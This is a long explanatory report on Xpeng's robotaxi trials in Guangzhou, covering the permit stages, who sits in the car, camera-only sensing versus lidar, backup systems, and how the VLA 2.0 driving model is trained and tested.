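# Xpeng's robotaxi rides with an empty driver's seat

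## What Xpeng announced, and who is in the car

Xpeng is a Chinese electric car maker based in the southern city of Guangzhou. On 25 November 2026 it announced that its robotaxi had begun carrying passengers there with nobody in the driver's seat. A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself and that passengers hail through an app. Xpeng builds its current robotaxi on the GX, an SUV it also sells to the public. It has called the service XPENG YOYO since October 2026.

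The empty driver's seat is a step towards a taxi without staff, which Xpeng has not yet achieved. Its employees may still ride elsewhere in the car or monitor it remotely. The company aims to start carrying passengers in 2027 without a safety operator, an employee who watches the automated system and can intervene.

### The announcement of 25 November

Xpeng has announced the start of 主驾无人载客体验, roughly "passenger experience with nobody in the driver's seat", according to *小鹏Robotaxi开启主驾无人载客体验，已获批L4级示范运营资质* (2026), a short item on the Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home). The company said it took eight months to begin road tests with no safety operator in the driver's seat, and eleven to get a permit for demonstration operation, the stage at which Guangzhou lets a company try out a robotaxi service with the public.

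He Xiaopeng, Xpeng's co-founder, chairman and chief executive, returned to the subject that afternoon at AI Day, the company's annual technology presentation. *何小鹏回应Robotaxi主驾无人载客* (smoothY蓝波, 2026), a post on the Chinese portal Sina, quoted his remarks. He said the robotaxi had obtained its demonstration permit, Xpeng had "recently" begun tests with the driver's seat empty, and the company planned to start demonstration operation without a driver at the end of the year.

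The company called the rides an "experience" in the morning, but by the afternoon they were being called a "test". TechWeb's *物理AI走向完整智能体竞争，小鹏发布图灵具身智能架构* (2026) also uses "passenger tests". Several of its sentences recur almost word for word in later coverage, which suggests that the text came from Xpeng. In English, Monika's *XPENG unveils Turing embodied intelligence architecture, advancing AI across vehicles and robots* (2026), written for the trade site Gasgoo, uses "passenger trials". "Trial" seems the fairest word, because "experience" sounds like something anyone can order, and on 25 November nobody could order a ride without an invitation.

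### Levels, operators and operating areas

Engineers sort automated cars by how much they still need a human. China's national standard has six levels, from 0 to 5, and matches the international scale from the engineering body SAE, as Internet Info Agency (2026) noted when Xpeng announced its first road-test permit.

Xpeng sells the public Level 2 driver assistance, in which the car steers and brakes but a human must supervise throughout. The newest version runs on VLA 2.0, a model that turns camera input into driving actions, and the robotaxi uses the same generation of model. According to company figures in TechWeb, assisted driving made up more than half of the distance travelled in the first month after the model's full release. A person was behind the wheel to catch mistakes for all of that assisted distance.

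A Level 4 vehicle "can operate without human intervention in defined conditions", according to Future Transport News' *XPENG rolls out first mass produced Robotaxi in Guangzhou*. It drives unsupervised and handles its own failures. If a Level 2 system misjudges a junction, the driver is supposed to brake or take the wheel, but a Level 4 system has to slow down, stop or pull over by itself because no driver can be relied on to step in.

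So only a Level 4 car should carry passengers with an empty driver's seat. But a company can develop a car to Level 4 and still keep an employee at the wheel, as Xpeng did when it began its road tests in January 2026. The level describes what the engineers designed the car to do, while who sits in it depends on how far the company and the authorities trust the design.

The "defined conditions" are the roads, hours and weather in which the car is designed and allowed to drive itself. China Daily's *Shanghai 'model' sets pace for robotaxi services* (2025) follows a 16-year-old, Tang Yuyang, who booked a car at the entrance of Century Park and paid 21 yuan (about $3) for 5.8 kilometres. Tang could book there because the park lay inside the zone that the city had designated for the service.

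A safety operator may sit in either front seat or work remotely. Another Shanghai service, which links the Disney resort with Pudong airport in about half an hour, keeps its operator in the driver's seat because part of the route runs on highways. The car can switch to manual driving in an emergency. The Shanghai Municipal Government still titled its announcement *Driverless robotaxi now connects Disney Resort and Pudong airport* (2025). In robotaxi news, "driverless" can describe a car with a person in the driver's seat, a person in the front passenger seat, or no staff on board.

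Remote assistance is help from staff outside the car. In some designs, staff only advise the system, for example by approving a way around a blocked lane. In others, they can drive the car remotely. He Xiaopeng disclosed in August that Xpeng had finished developing a platform for what it calls "cloud takeover", IT之家 reported. The name suggests that staff can do more than advise, though the name alone is weak evidence of how the system works.

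### Three stages that reports run together

Xpeng says it has begun passenger trials with an empty driver's seat. It plans demonstration operations, also with an empty driver's seat, in parts of Guangzhou by the end of 2026, and aims to carry passengers with no safety operator in 2027.

There is little information about the passenger trials beyond the word "recently". *小鹏Robotaxi再放大招！终端市场定制车型YOYO01官宣* (2026), published by the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 on the day of the announcement, explains that the driver's seat no longer has a safety operator, as it did in earlier tests, so the car has to perceive the road, decide and steer using its own systems, within the conditions its permit allows. This is correct, but an employee in another seat or at a remote desk could still step in, and nobody outside Xpeng knows how often one has.

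Xpeng already holds a permit for demonstration operation across the whole of Guangzhou, which it announced on 26 October, as 凤凰网科技's *小鹏Robotaxi获批L4级示范运营资质，初期凭邀请码体验* (2026) reported. By the end of December, it plans to add rides with an empty driver's seat, but only in "some areas". Gasgoo's summary omits the empty seat and says Xpeng plans to "begin demonstration operations in selected areas", as though it had no demonstration service yet. 爱范儿's *Robotaxi 即将开启无人运营、机器人脱稿演讲，小鹏科技日迎来了自己的「奇点时刻」* (2026) overstates the plan in its headline, which says "unmanned operation" is about to start. The article itself correctly separates the trials from the year-end plan and says that only the driver's seat is empty in both.

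Xpeng's 2027 target has become a little vaguer. When the first production car left the line in May 2026, Xpeng said it aimed for fully autonomous operations without an "on-site safety officer" by early 2027. In August, He Xiaopeng spoke of carrying passengers without a safety operator "next year", and in October 快科技's *没有司机的出租车登场！小鹏Robotaxi定名“悠游”打车小程序已上线* (2026) gave the goal only as 2027. Xpeng may still be aiming for early 2027, but the later reports don't specify that. Operations without an "on-site" officer could also still have staff supervising remotely.

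On 5 December, at a party for Xpeng's twelfth anniversary, He Xiaopeng announced that the robotaxi would open to the public that month, according to IT之家's *小鹏悠游Robotaxi本月正式对公众开放* (2026). Xpeng could do this by dropping the invitation codes and keeping a safety operator in the driver's seat across most of the city, or by opening only the areas where the seat is empty. The report doesn't say which. It still describes the rides with an empty driver's seat as tests and places the demonstration operation at the end of the year.

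Pony.ai, an automated-driving company, has already gone through these stages in Guangzhou. It started a commercial service in the city's Nansha district in 2022 with a safety driver behind the wheel, and took roughly a year and a half to remove the driver. It has charged for fully driverless rides there since January 2024, with orders open from 8:00 to 22:30, as GDToday's *Inside a futuristic driverless taxi in Guangzhou* (2024) reported. Xpeng is giving itself at most 14 months, from its demonstration permit to the end of 2027, but has the advantage of following another company in the same city.

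### Who sits where

The phrase in Xpeng's announcement, 主驾无人, is narrower than most translations of it. 主驾 is the main driving position, as distinct from 副驾, the front passenger seat, and 无人 means that nobody is there. The phrase therefore means that the driver's seat is empty, without specifying whether anyone is in the other seats. Translating it as "driverless" overstates what Xpeng announced, and "no front-seat driver" could wrongly suggest that both front seats are empty.

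Two articles on Sina's finance site describe who else is in the car. 洗车日 (2026), in *小鹏主驾无人的Robotaxi，普通用户现在能约到体验吗？*, said that a safety operator still sits in the front passenger seat and that riders need an invitation code. 车友歇脚处 (2026), in *主驾连安全员都没有，小鹏Robotaxi坐起来真的安全吗？*, made the same two claims. Both articles end with a notice that an AI system generated the text from public information. The two accounts published them seven seconds apart, and they share much of their technical detail, so they hardly count as independent sources.

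At least one of them also contains a mistake. 车友歇脚处 says the passenger trials began eight months after Xpeng's first road tests with a safety operator. Xpeng gave eight months as the time between those tests and the first road tests with an empty driver's seat. The passenger trials began about ten months after road testing started in January. Because 车友歇脚处 gets this published figure wrong, it is a poor source for an unpublished one.

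The claim about invitations is better supported because Xpeng has confirmed it for the service as a whole. According to 凤凰网科技, the head of its robotaxi business said in October that users would still need an invitation code during the first phase of demonstration operation. Xpeng has not said whether the passengers in the trials are these invited users or its own employees.

The claim about the front passenger seat remains unconfirmed. He Xiaopeng did not mention that seat in his quoted stage remarks, and neither did the reporters at IT之家, 快科技 or Gasgoo. The claim has some indirect support, because Xpeng aims to do without an on-site safety officer by early 2027 and so presumably still has one on site in November 2026.

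But other evidence suggests that the employee is not in the car. In August Xpeng obtained a permit for remote testing, which lets it run tests without a safety operator in the driver's seat. Xpeng's statements are consistent with an employee in the front passenger seat, one at a remote desk, or both. On balance, it seems more likely that an employee is in the car, and a video from the back seat would show whether that is right.

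Xpeng has published little else that would help outsiders assess the trials. It has not disclosed the size of the fleet, the number of rides with an empty driver's seat, or the routes and hours of those rides. Xpeng reported more than 2,000 internal test rides in August, and 快科技 put the figure at more than 2,200 on 8 October. Both counts predate the announcement by weeks and cover internal tests of the whole service, from the order in the app to the drop-off. They show that Xpeng can dispatch a car and complete a trip, but not how the car performs when the driver's seat is empty.

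### The company and its timetable

Xpeng makes most of its cars in Guangzhou and nearby Zhaoqing, and its shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, according to its company profile. Since November 2025 it has called itself a "global embodied intelligence company", a label meant to include humanoid robots and robotaxis as well as cars. Most of its revenue still comes from cars. In the third quarter of 2026 Xpeng delivered 118,390 vehicles and took in 24.28 billion yuan, both company records, according to 孙 (2026), *小鹏集团三季度净亏8.7亿元，机器人明年将进门店试用*. Its net loss was 870 million yuan, more than double the 380 million of a year earlier but well below the 1.34 billion of the previous quarter.

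Xpeng builds its robotaxi on the GX, a car it already makes by the thousand and which accounted for nearly a fifth of the quarter's deliveries. But the quarter's loss limits how long Xpeng can pay for a service that earns little. He Xiaopeng told investors that the near-term goal was to make the car business profitable and cash-flow positive so that it could fund longer-term projects. Xpeng also plans to have partners run large fleets.

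Xpeng's robotaxi plan is barely a year old. *Xpeng targets 2026 with three robotaxi models and mass produced humanoid robot* (TechNode, 2025) reported its launch. *小鹏汽车Robotaxi内测第一单完成，CEO何小鹏“首吃螃蟹* (实时速报, 2026) relayed He Xiaopeng's account of the months leading up to the first internal ride, and *Xpeng robotaxi rolls off the production line* (Leggett, 2026) covered the start of production.

| Date | Step | Reported by |
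|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Xpeng announces three robotaxi models for 2026, with pilot operations in Guangzhou and other cities | TechNode |
| January 2026 | Xpeng obtains a Guangzhou road-test permit and begins regular tests on public roads | 实时速报 |
| March 2026 | Xpeng announces the permit and sets up a robotaxi business unit | Internet Info Agency; 实时速报 |
| May 2026 | The first mass-produced GX robotaxi leaves the production line | Leggett |
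| 9 July 2026 | He Xiaopeng takes the first internal test ride ordered through the app | 实时速报 |
| August 2026 | Xpeng obtains a remote-testing permit, which allows tests with an empty driver's seat | 快科技 |
| 8 October 2026 | Xpeng names the service XPENG YOYO and hands out invitation codes | 快科技 |
| 26 October 2026 | Xpeng announces its permit for demonstration operation across Guangzhou | 凤凰网科技 |
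| 25 November 2026 | Xpeng announces passenger trials with an empty driver's seat | IT之家 |

Xpeng often cites periods of eleven months and eight months. The eleven months run from the plan of November 2025 to the demonstration permit of October 2026. The eight months run from the first road tests with a person in the driver's seat to the first without one. Counting from January puts the first empty-seat tests at around September, shortly after the remote-testing permit. In July, He Xiaopeng had used "eight months" for a different period, from the plan to the first internal ride. Neither figure covers the first passenger trip with an empty driver's seat, and Xpeng has not said when that took place.

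## Choosing the sensors and building in backups

When something fails in an ordinary car, the driver deals with it. Even a Level 3 car, which drives itself in some conditions, must alert the driver when it reaches its limits, according to *What Is A Robotaxi?*, a guide from the American chipmaker NVIDIA. A Level 4 car with an empty driver's seat has no driver to alert. An employee in the front passenger seat cannot reach the usual pedals, and one at a remote desk depends on a mobile connection. The car has to handle its own failures, so it needs parts that an ordinary car can do without.

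### Coming to a safe stop

The car must first detect the fault. It's easy to detect a computer that has stopped responding, but a camera with mud on its lens still sends a picture, and a failing sensor can report a wrong but plausible speed. Engineers catch such faults by measuring the same thing in two ways. If the wheel sensors report 50 km/h and the camera images suggest 30 km/h, at least one of them is wrong.

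The car must also keep steering and braking. A factory robot can cut its own power and freeze, but a car that loses power at speed keeps rolling. Carmakers therefore build in redundancy, meaning duplicate steering, braking, power or computing that takes over when the main system fails. The duplicate has to be separate from the original, because two steering motors that share a cable will both fail if it breaks.

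Where the car should stop depends on which equipment still works. The side of the road is usually safest, but getting there may mean changing lanes, which is dangerous if the side cameras have failed. Stopping in the lane with the hazard lights on may then be safer, though in a tunnel it endangers everyone behind. Once the car has stopped, it has to let the passengers out and call for help.

快科技 reported in October that Xpeng says its backups take over within 100 milliseconds. A car at 60 km/h travels about 1.7 metres in that time. Firm braking from the same speed takes roughly another 23 metres, so the delay adds little to the stopping distance. If the steering failed on a curve with a radius of 100 metres and the car ran straight on until the backup took over, it would end up only about 1.5 centimetres off its line.

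Those sums are right only if the 100 milliseconds begin when the part fails, and Xpeng doesn't specify whether they begin then or when the car detects the failure. If detection took a second, the same car would continue straight for nearly 17 metres and stray 1.4 metres, enough to leave a typical lane. An independent laboratory could measure the whole interval by cutting a steering circuit on a test track.

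### What is in the GX robotaxi

The GX is nearly 5.3 metres long, and its driving system runs on four Turing chips that Xpeng designed itself. Xpeng rates them at 3,000 TOPS (trillion operations per second) in total. The Chinese carmaker Geely has given its EVA Cab robotaxi two Nvidia chips rated at 1,400 TOPS together, according to Electrek's *XPeng (XPEV) rolls first mass-produced robotaxi off the line, a China first* (2026). Computing power limits how large a driving model the car can run, but the rating doesn't measure how well the model drives.

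Four chips could also provide a backup, but only if the car can still drive safely after losing one. If the driving model needs all 3,000 TOPS, there is no spare capacity. Xpeng's figure doesn't show how the work is divided among the chips.

Xpeng describes the robotaxi's sensing as a "pure vision solution", which relies on cameras and does not use lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The car also drives without high-definition maps, which record lanes, kerbs and traffic lights to within centimetres. Whether it has radar is unclear. Inside China Auto's *XPeng Announces Robotaxis, Updated ADAS, New Robot, and New Flying Car* (2025) called the planned system "vision and radar-based". 雷科技's *试完小鹏GX，我服了* (2026), a test drive of the consumer GX, credited that car's radar and ultrasonic sensors with judging distances better than an experienced driver. Xpeng may use "pure vision"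 to mean only that a car has no lidar, in which case the robotaxi could have radar too.

Xpeng advertises a sixfold redundancy, but lists of what it covers differ. Global China EV's *Xpeng plans 2026 rollout of three L4 robotaxis using pure-vision ADAS* (2025) named six systems with backups when Xpeng announced its robotaxi plan. Electrek's *XPeng unveils GX flagship SUV with 750 km range* (2026) named a different six for the consumer GX. 快科技's October report on the robotaxi itself mentioned six layers but named only three.

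| System with a backup | Robotaxi plan, November 2025 | Consumer GX, April 2026 | GX robotaxi, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Braking | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power supply | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Communications | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Perception | Yes | Not named | Not named |
| Computing | Yes | Not named | Not named |
| Drive | Not named | Yes | Not named |
| Unlocking | Not named | Yes | Not named |

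Electrek reported in May that the robotaxi and the consumer car share the same six-layer design. If so, the April list applies to both, and the robotaxi's backups are in doubt for perception and computing, the two systems that replace the driver's eyes and judgement. It seems more likely, though this is a guess, that Xpeng counts the layers differently for different audiences. A buyer with a family cares whether the doors open after a crash, and a robotaxi without a backup computer would be hard to defend.

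Backup steering is especially important in the GX because it steers by wire. The system, which Xpeng developed with the German supplier Bosch, has no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels. If the power steering fails in most cars, a driver can still turn the wheels by hand, with effort. Nobody could do that in a GX, so the car needs a second way of steering and a second source of electricity to run it.

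### A production car or a retrofitted one

Robotaxi developers that don't make cars have usually bought finished ones and added their own equipment. 爱范儿 described how Waymo, the American robotaxi company, and the older Chinese developers surrounded the car body with expensive sensors to reduce the risk of error. The method worked, but each car was expensive and slow to convert. In 2017 a single top-end lidar cost several hundred thousand yuan, according to 电科技网's *激光雷达不是护城河* (2026), a self-published commentary on the sensor dispute. A whole GX now costs about the same, with the consumer version on sale since May from 269,800 yuan, according to 42HOW's *Xpeng GX的技术如何颠覆SUV市场?* (2026).

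Xpeng bases its robotaxi on the GX, a car it already makes in volume. It can spread the cost of design and tooling over private buyers, and its factory can fit the robotaxi's equipment on the assembly line. Private owners also find faults in the shared parts. Xpeng delivered somewhat more than 20,000 GXs in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate it would take more than a decade to put a million on the road. Electrek's description of validating the hardware in "millions of consumer cars" is therefore too generous.

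The benefit also depends on how much the two versions share. Electrek says both have four Turing chips, but 雷科技 says the robotaxi has one more than the top consumer version, the Ultra. According to Global China EV, Xpeng said in November 2025 that its consumer Ultra models would not have robotaxi-grade hardware. Private owners can't test a part their cars lack. They also drive for an hour or two a day, while a taxi may run from morning to night, so brakes, doors and cameras will wear out sooner in the robotaxi.

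The cost figures for the car are rough. Before Xpeng had shown the GX version, eWeek's *Chinese EV Maker XPENG Launches Robotaxis, Robots, and Flying Cars* reported that each planned robotaxi would cost under 200,000 yuan, or about $28,000. 雷科技 later estimated that a GX costs between 220,000 and 250,000 yuan to make, and the robotaxi slightly more because of the extra chip. The reviewer worked backwards from Xpeng's first-quarter gross margin on cars of 12.1%. That margin averages all Xpeng's models, so the estimate could easily be wrong for the GX. It may be too low, since more than 80% of GX orders were for the expensive Ultra.

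Pony.ai, which uses lidar and works with other companies' vehicles, expects its 2027 robotaxi to cost less than 230,000 yuan, its chief executive, Peng Jun, said at the Beijing motor show in April. This is a target from a company with cars to promote, so it should be treated with caution, as should Xpeng's early figure. But if both targets and the estimate are roughly right, a carmaker's robotaxi and a specialist's now cost almost the same. This matters because the car is one of the main costs behind each fare. 雷科技 expects Xpeng to benefit as higher GX sales bring down the price of parts.

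Tesla and Geely designed their robotaxis, the Cybercab and the EVA Cab, from scratch without a steering wheel. Omitting the wheel frees space for passengers, but an employee can't get in and drive a stranded car away. The GX keeps its driver's seat and controls, so Xpeng could begin road tests with a safety operator at the wheel and then remove the operator without changing the car. Xpeng's own purpose-built model, YOYO-01, is due in 2027.

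### Cameras, lidar and radar

Cameras can capture the words on a road sign, the colour of a traffic light and a police officer's uniform, and they are cheap enough to fit all round the car. But a single image doesn't directly measure distance, so the software has to estimate it by comparing images from overlapping cameras, tracking how objects move between frames, or using what it has learned about their usual size. An overturned lorry has an unfamiliar shape, and if it is dark and unlit, it may hardly show up until the headlights reach it. Low sun can wash out the image altogether.

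Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in complete darkness. It sends out a laser pulse and calculates the distance to an object from the time the echo takes to return, which is 0.2 microseconds for an object 30 metres away. It can detect an object without identifying it, so a fallen tree and a mattress both appear as something solid in the road. But lidar can't tell a red light from a green one, dark surfaces return weak echoes, and fog and heavy rain scatter the pulses.

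Radar does the same with radio waves, which pass through fog and rain much better. It also directly measures how fast an object is approaching. But its picture is coarse, and it can have trouble telling a stopped car from a metal sign above the road.

The faster the car goes, the farther ahead it must see. At 60 km/h the GX would need about 25 metres to stop, counting the 80 milliseconds or less that Xpeng says its VLA 2.0 driving model takes to respond. At 120 km/h it would need about 95 metres, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A camera-only car has an easier task on a lit city street than on a dark motorway, and Xpeng can reduce the risk by choosing its operating area accordingly.

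Adding sensors also creates a problem, because their readings can conflict. If radar detects an obstacle but the camera shows a clear road, the car has to select which reading to use. If it selects the wrong one, it may brake hard for a harmless sign or ignore a real obstacle. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued in August 2025 that such conflicts make cars with lidar and radar less safe.

The counterargument is that a disagreement between two kinds of sensor warns of a possible error, and a car with only one kind gets no such warning. Suppose a camera system and a lidar system each miss one unlit obstacle in 10,000. If their errors were unrelated, both would miss the same obstacle only once in 100 million cases. These numbers are invented, and real errors are never fully unrelated, since heavy rain affects both sensors. But two cameras facing the same low sun will fail together far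 more often than a camera and a lidar will.

This is also why a backup for perception is less useful in Xpeng's car than a backup for steering. A second camera helps if the first one breaks, but much less if the first one is working and still cannot see.

### Why Xpeng dropped lidar and its rivals keep it

Xpeng fitted lidar to some of its earlier cars. After the GX launch in May, He Xiaopeng said that lidar is a good thing and that many other industries need it, but that cars no longer do. IT之家's *小鹏回应网传“L3 必须双冗余、L4 必须加激光雷达”* (2026) quoted the remark, which includes no reasons for this view.

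XPENG's release says the system can move between cities and even countries, and it presents the lack of lidar and high-definition maps as part of the same approach. Portability is a strong argument for doing without the maps. Somebody has to survey every road before the service opens and update the map whenever workers repaint a lane, and a company that wants to supply partners worldwide would have to repeat that in each city. Portability is a weak argument for leaving out lidar, because a car can use lidar without a detailed map, and a laser measures distance the same way in Paris as in Guangzhou.

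Cost is a weaker reason to leave out lidar than it once was. Hesai, a Chinese lidar maker, sold its sensors for an average of about 1,441 yuan in the first quarter of 2026, according to 电科技网. Four at that price would add less than 6,000 yuan to a car, or about 2.5% of Pony.ai's target. The true cost is higher, because the average includes cheap short-range units and the car also needs extra wiring, cleaning and computing. Still, lidar could pay for itself if it prevented even one serious crash over a robotaxi's working life.

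Another reason for Xpeng to leave out lidar is that the robotaxi uses the same generation of driving model as its consumer cars, which have none. If the robotaxi had lidar, recordings from private cars would lack some of the data the model needs to learn from. Dropping lidar avoids this mismatch, which is an advantage for a company with many customers and few robotaxis, but it doesn't improve the cameras' performance at night.

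The established robotaxi companies have made the opposite choice. Apollo Go, the service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, and Pony.ai both rely on lidar and detailed maps, 快科技 noted when Xpeng received its demonstration permit. WeRide, another Chinese developer, gives its GXR robotaxi its own sensor suite and backups for the chassis, computing and brakes, according to AutoTechInsight, an automotive research service. The stated aim is to prevent a single failure from disabling the car. Waymo combines cameras, lidar and radar and describes them as complementary, since each works in conditions where another doesn't. Geely's new EVA Cab also includes lidar among its 43 sensors, so the choice isn't limited to companies that started when cameras were worse.

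These companies also have a reason to keep lidar, since they built their software around it and would have to redo much of that software to drop the sensor. Xpeng would have to change its cars to bring lidar back. The number of companies on each side is therefore weak evidence about which choice is better.

Chinese regulators have so far left the choice of sensors open. In June 2026 a video blogger wrote that a new national standard would require cameras and radar at Level 3 and lidar at Level 4. Yu Tao, an Xpeng vice-president, called this fake news. 九派财经's *L3必须双冗余、L4必须加激光雷达？* (2026) checked the draft the industry ministry had published on 16 June and found no mention of lidar or millimetre-wave radar. The standard would take effect on 1 July 2027 under the draft.

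According to 快科技's *L4必须加激光雷达！小鹏副总裁：新国标连激光雷达这个词都没提* (2026), Yu said the standard sets results, such as reliably detecting obstacles and coping when equipment degrades, and leaves the choice of hardware to the manufacturer. This helps Xpeng, but the company has to prove that its cars achieve those results. An inspector could confirm that a car has lidar by looking at it, but confirming reliable detection requires tests with dark obstacles, glare and dirty lenses. A camera-only car has to pass those tests without a second kind of sensor to fall back on.

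### Tesla's robotaxis as evidence

Tesla is the best-known company to run a public robotaxi service using the same approach as Xpeng. It opened the service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with safety monitors in the front passenger seat. It began adding unsupervised cars in January 2026 and had expanded to Dallas and Houston by May, Electrek reported. So a car that relies on cameras can carry paying passengers with no employee on board, at least on roads and in weather that the company selects. This counts against the argument that Level 4 is impossible without lidar.

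The safety of those cars is harder to judge. American law requires companies to report crashes involving automated cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator. Tesla reported several from Austin in the first months of the service but had the descriptions withheld as confidential business information. Without them, outsiders couldn't tell whether a camera had missed something, which would count against the choice of sensors, or whether the cause was unrelated to the sensors, such as a poor decision by the software or another driver hitting a stationary Tesla.

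The regulator has examined the sensor question more directly in Tesla's consumer cars. In October 2024 it opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving, Tesla's Level 2 system, after four crashes in poor visibility from conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The investigators wanted to know whether the system could recognise when its view was impaired and respond properly. In May 2025, before the Austin launch, the regulator asked Tesla how its robotaxis would handle the same conditions.

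Four crashes among more than two million cars are weak evidence of how often the system fails, and a human driver was supposed to be supervising in each case. But they show that the weakness occurs in practice, and why the car has to detect when a camera can't see, even if it isn't broken. A system that checks only for broken parts will keep driving when the sun blinds a camera.

None of this applies directly to Xpeng. Its cameras, chips and driving model differ from Tesla's, its cars may have radar, and Guangzhou's streets are full of electric scooters that are rare in Austin. A good record for Tesla would show only that the approach can work, though a bad one would be a reason to ask Xpeng harder questions. Waymo's crash record is better documented, but it can't isolate the effect of lidar either, because Waymo also has detailed maps and many more years of experience. A fairer test would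 run the same car with and without lidar on the same roads at night and count the obstacles each version missed.

The limits Xpeng sets on the service will provide some evidence sooner. If it runs the empty-seat service only in daylight and dry weather, it probably has doubts about its cameras. Guangzhou gets most of its rain between April and September, so a service that starts at the end of December will run for several months before the weather most likely to impair the cameras arrives.

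## Training and testing the driving model

VLA 2.0, the model that drives Xpeng's robotaxi, is a neural network. Xpeng's engineers trained it on recordings of people driving, adjusting its internal numbers until its output came close to what those people did, instead of writing a rule for every situation on the road. Such a model can cope with scenes that no engineer anticipated, but nobody can tell from its code what it will do at the next junction. Xpeng has to find out by testing, and must do much of that testing before it runs the cars with an empty driver's seat.

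### From camera frames to steering and braking

Xpeng's Foundation Model Team described this kind of model in detail in *XCoT-VLA* (2026). The team doesn't say that the robotaxi uses its model, but Xpeng's presentations of VLA 2.0 fit the same outline.

An encoder cuts images from cameras all round the car into patches and turns them into tokens, lists of numbers that represent what the patches contain. Other tokens represent the car's speed, its recent path and the next navigation instruction. The network combines information from all the tokens, so a left-turn instruction and a cyclist in a side camera's image can together lead the car to wait.

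The output is 24 pairs of numbers, one for each quarter of a second over the next six seconds. In each pair, one number sets how hard the car accelerates or brakes, and the other sets how far it changes its heading. Adding up the pairs gives a path. For example, if a car is doing 60 km/h and every pair tells it to brake at a gentle 2 metres per second squared without turning, the path runs straight ahead for 64 metres, and the car is still moving at 17 km/h at the end.

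The network produces these numbers by flow matching, which starts with random numbers and shifts them step by step towards a plausible path. Different starting numbers can lead to different paths. VLA 2.0 generates several and picks a more human-like one, according to 凤凰网科技's *小鹏汽车宣布进入主驾无人关键道路验证阶段，第二代VLA实现L2至L4能力贯通* (2026). Xpeng trains this choice by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and is scored on each attempt. Other drivers find a human-like path easy to predict, but such a path can also copy human faults, such as driving too fast or too close to other cars.

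A separate control system then turns the path into steering and braking. The car follows only the first fraction of a second of each plan before the network produces a new one from fresh images. XCoT-VLA allows 83 milliseconds per plan, or 12 plans a second.

In August 2026 Xpeng updated the model to keep information from the previous 30 seconds and predict what nearby road users may do over the next six, 凤凰网科技 reported. The earlier information helps when a child walks behind a parked van, because the latest images show only the van. Xpeng began the full rollout to its consumer cars on 22 September, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026).

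### Separate modules, language and direct action

Older automated cars divide the work between modules. A perception module lists the objects around the car, a prediction module forecasts where they will go, and a planning module chooses a path. Each handover loses detail. For example, the planning module may receive a pedestrian's position, one metre from the kerb, but not the fact that the pedestrian is looking at a phone. A single network that replaces these modules can use any detail that proved useful in training.

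Separate modules are easier to test than a single network, as Xpeng's paper *X-World* (2026) acknowledges. Engineers can measure how many pedestrians a perception module misses, but they mostly have to judge a single network by how the car drives. After a mistake, they also have more trouble telling whether the network overlooked a pedestrian or misjudged what the pedestrian would do next.

Another Xpeng team recovered some of this visibility in *X-Mind* (2026). Its model first draws a simple overhead map of the next few seconds, then uses it to plan a path. Engineers can check whether the pedestrian is on the map. The map also improved the driving, reducing the average sideways gap between the model's path and the human driver's from 24 to 18 centimetres. Adding the map increased the basic model's computing time by only 10%, while predicting full camera images multiplied it by 22.

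Many earlier vision-language-action models wrote something like "a cyclist is ahead, so slow down" before producing a path. Language lets a model explain itself and follow instructions, but it adds substantial delay, as *RT-VLA* (2026) noted. Xpeng designed VLA 2.0 to go from images to actions without writing a description first.

XCoT-VLA measured how producing such a description affects the model's performance by comparing a model with no reasoning step, one that wrote explanations, and one that chose a few short codes from a fixed list, such as "yield to a hazard" or "hold at a red light". Each error in the table is the average distance between the model's planned position after six seconds and the human driver's actual position at that time.

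| Reasoning step | Length in tokens | Time for reasoning | Distance at 60 km/h | Sideways error | Error along the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | None | None | 0.74 m | 4.35 m |
| Written explanation | 40–80 | 279–307 ms | 4.7–5.1 m | 0.78 m | 3.50 m |
| Short codes | 2–6 | 39–66 ms | 0.6–1.1 m | 0.58 m | 3.09 m |

Written explanations helped the model judge its speed but made its steering slightly worse. The short codes improved both and fitted within the 83 milliseconds. The times were measured on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, and leave out image processing and the final path calculation, so they don't show how quickly the robotaxi responds.

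The codes also have a weakness, because the team labelled most of the training data by having vision-language models infer why recorded drivers had acted as they did. If a driver slowed for a pothole and the models attributed this to a pedestrian, the driving model learned the wrong reason. People labelled 200,000 of the 3.6 million examples by hand, concentrating on complicated encounters.

### Reaction time as distance

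Xpeng says VLA 2.0 responds in under 80 milliseconds. At 60 km/h, a car travels about 1.3 metres in 80 milliseconds and about 17 metres in a second. A human driver often needs a second or more to react to something unexpected. If both then brake equally hard, the car with the faster reaction stops more than 15 metres earlier, which can be enough to avoid hitting a pedestrian.

The real delay is probably a little longer. The brakes need time to build up pressure, and the camera won't capture something that appears just after one frame until the next. At 12 frames a second, the rate of Xpeng's training recordings, that delay could add another 1.4 metres. Xpeng announced in August that response was 300% faster, but without the original response time, the percentage can't be converted into metres.

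Faster computing helps when a driving model misreads a single frame, because the next plan can correct the error, but not when the model misreads the scene in every frame. A model that keeps mistaking a concrete block for a plastic bag will drive into it however quickly it computes. In one example from *X-Foresight* (2026), by Xpeng's predictive world model team, an older model entered a roundabout and headed for the nearest exit, although the navigation route used a later one. A faster chip would not have prevented this mistake.

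### Training data and computing

Xpeng's largest published training set for driving contains about 280,000 hours of recordings, or about 32 years of non-stop driving. The X-Foresight team divided them into 34 million clips, each filmed by seven cameras. About 87% of the recordings are from cities. Encounters with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users make up 6.2%, or roughly 17,000 hours. A particular danger, such as a child falling off a scooter in front of the car at night, may still appear only a few times.

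The team trained its full-scale model on 1,024 graphics processors. It did not give the number of parameters (adjustable values), the usual measure of a model's size. It also did not publish how long the training took, so the total amount of computation is unknown.

Training the model to predict future camera images as well as actions improved its plans. On Xpeng's own data, the share of moments at which the model failed a collision check fell from 0.228% to 0.191%. These figures are not crash rates, because the model replans many times a second and may correct a bad plan before the car carries it out. But the models with and without image prediction were trained on the same amount of hardware, so the comparison is decent evidence that predicting images helps.

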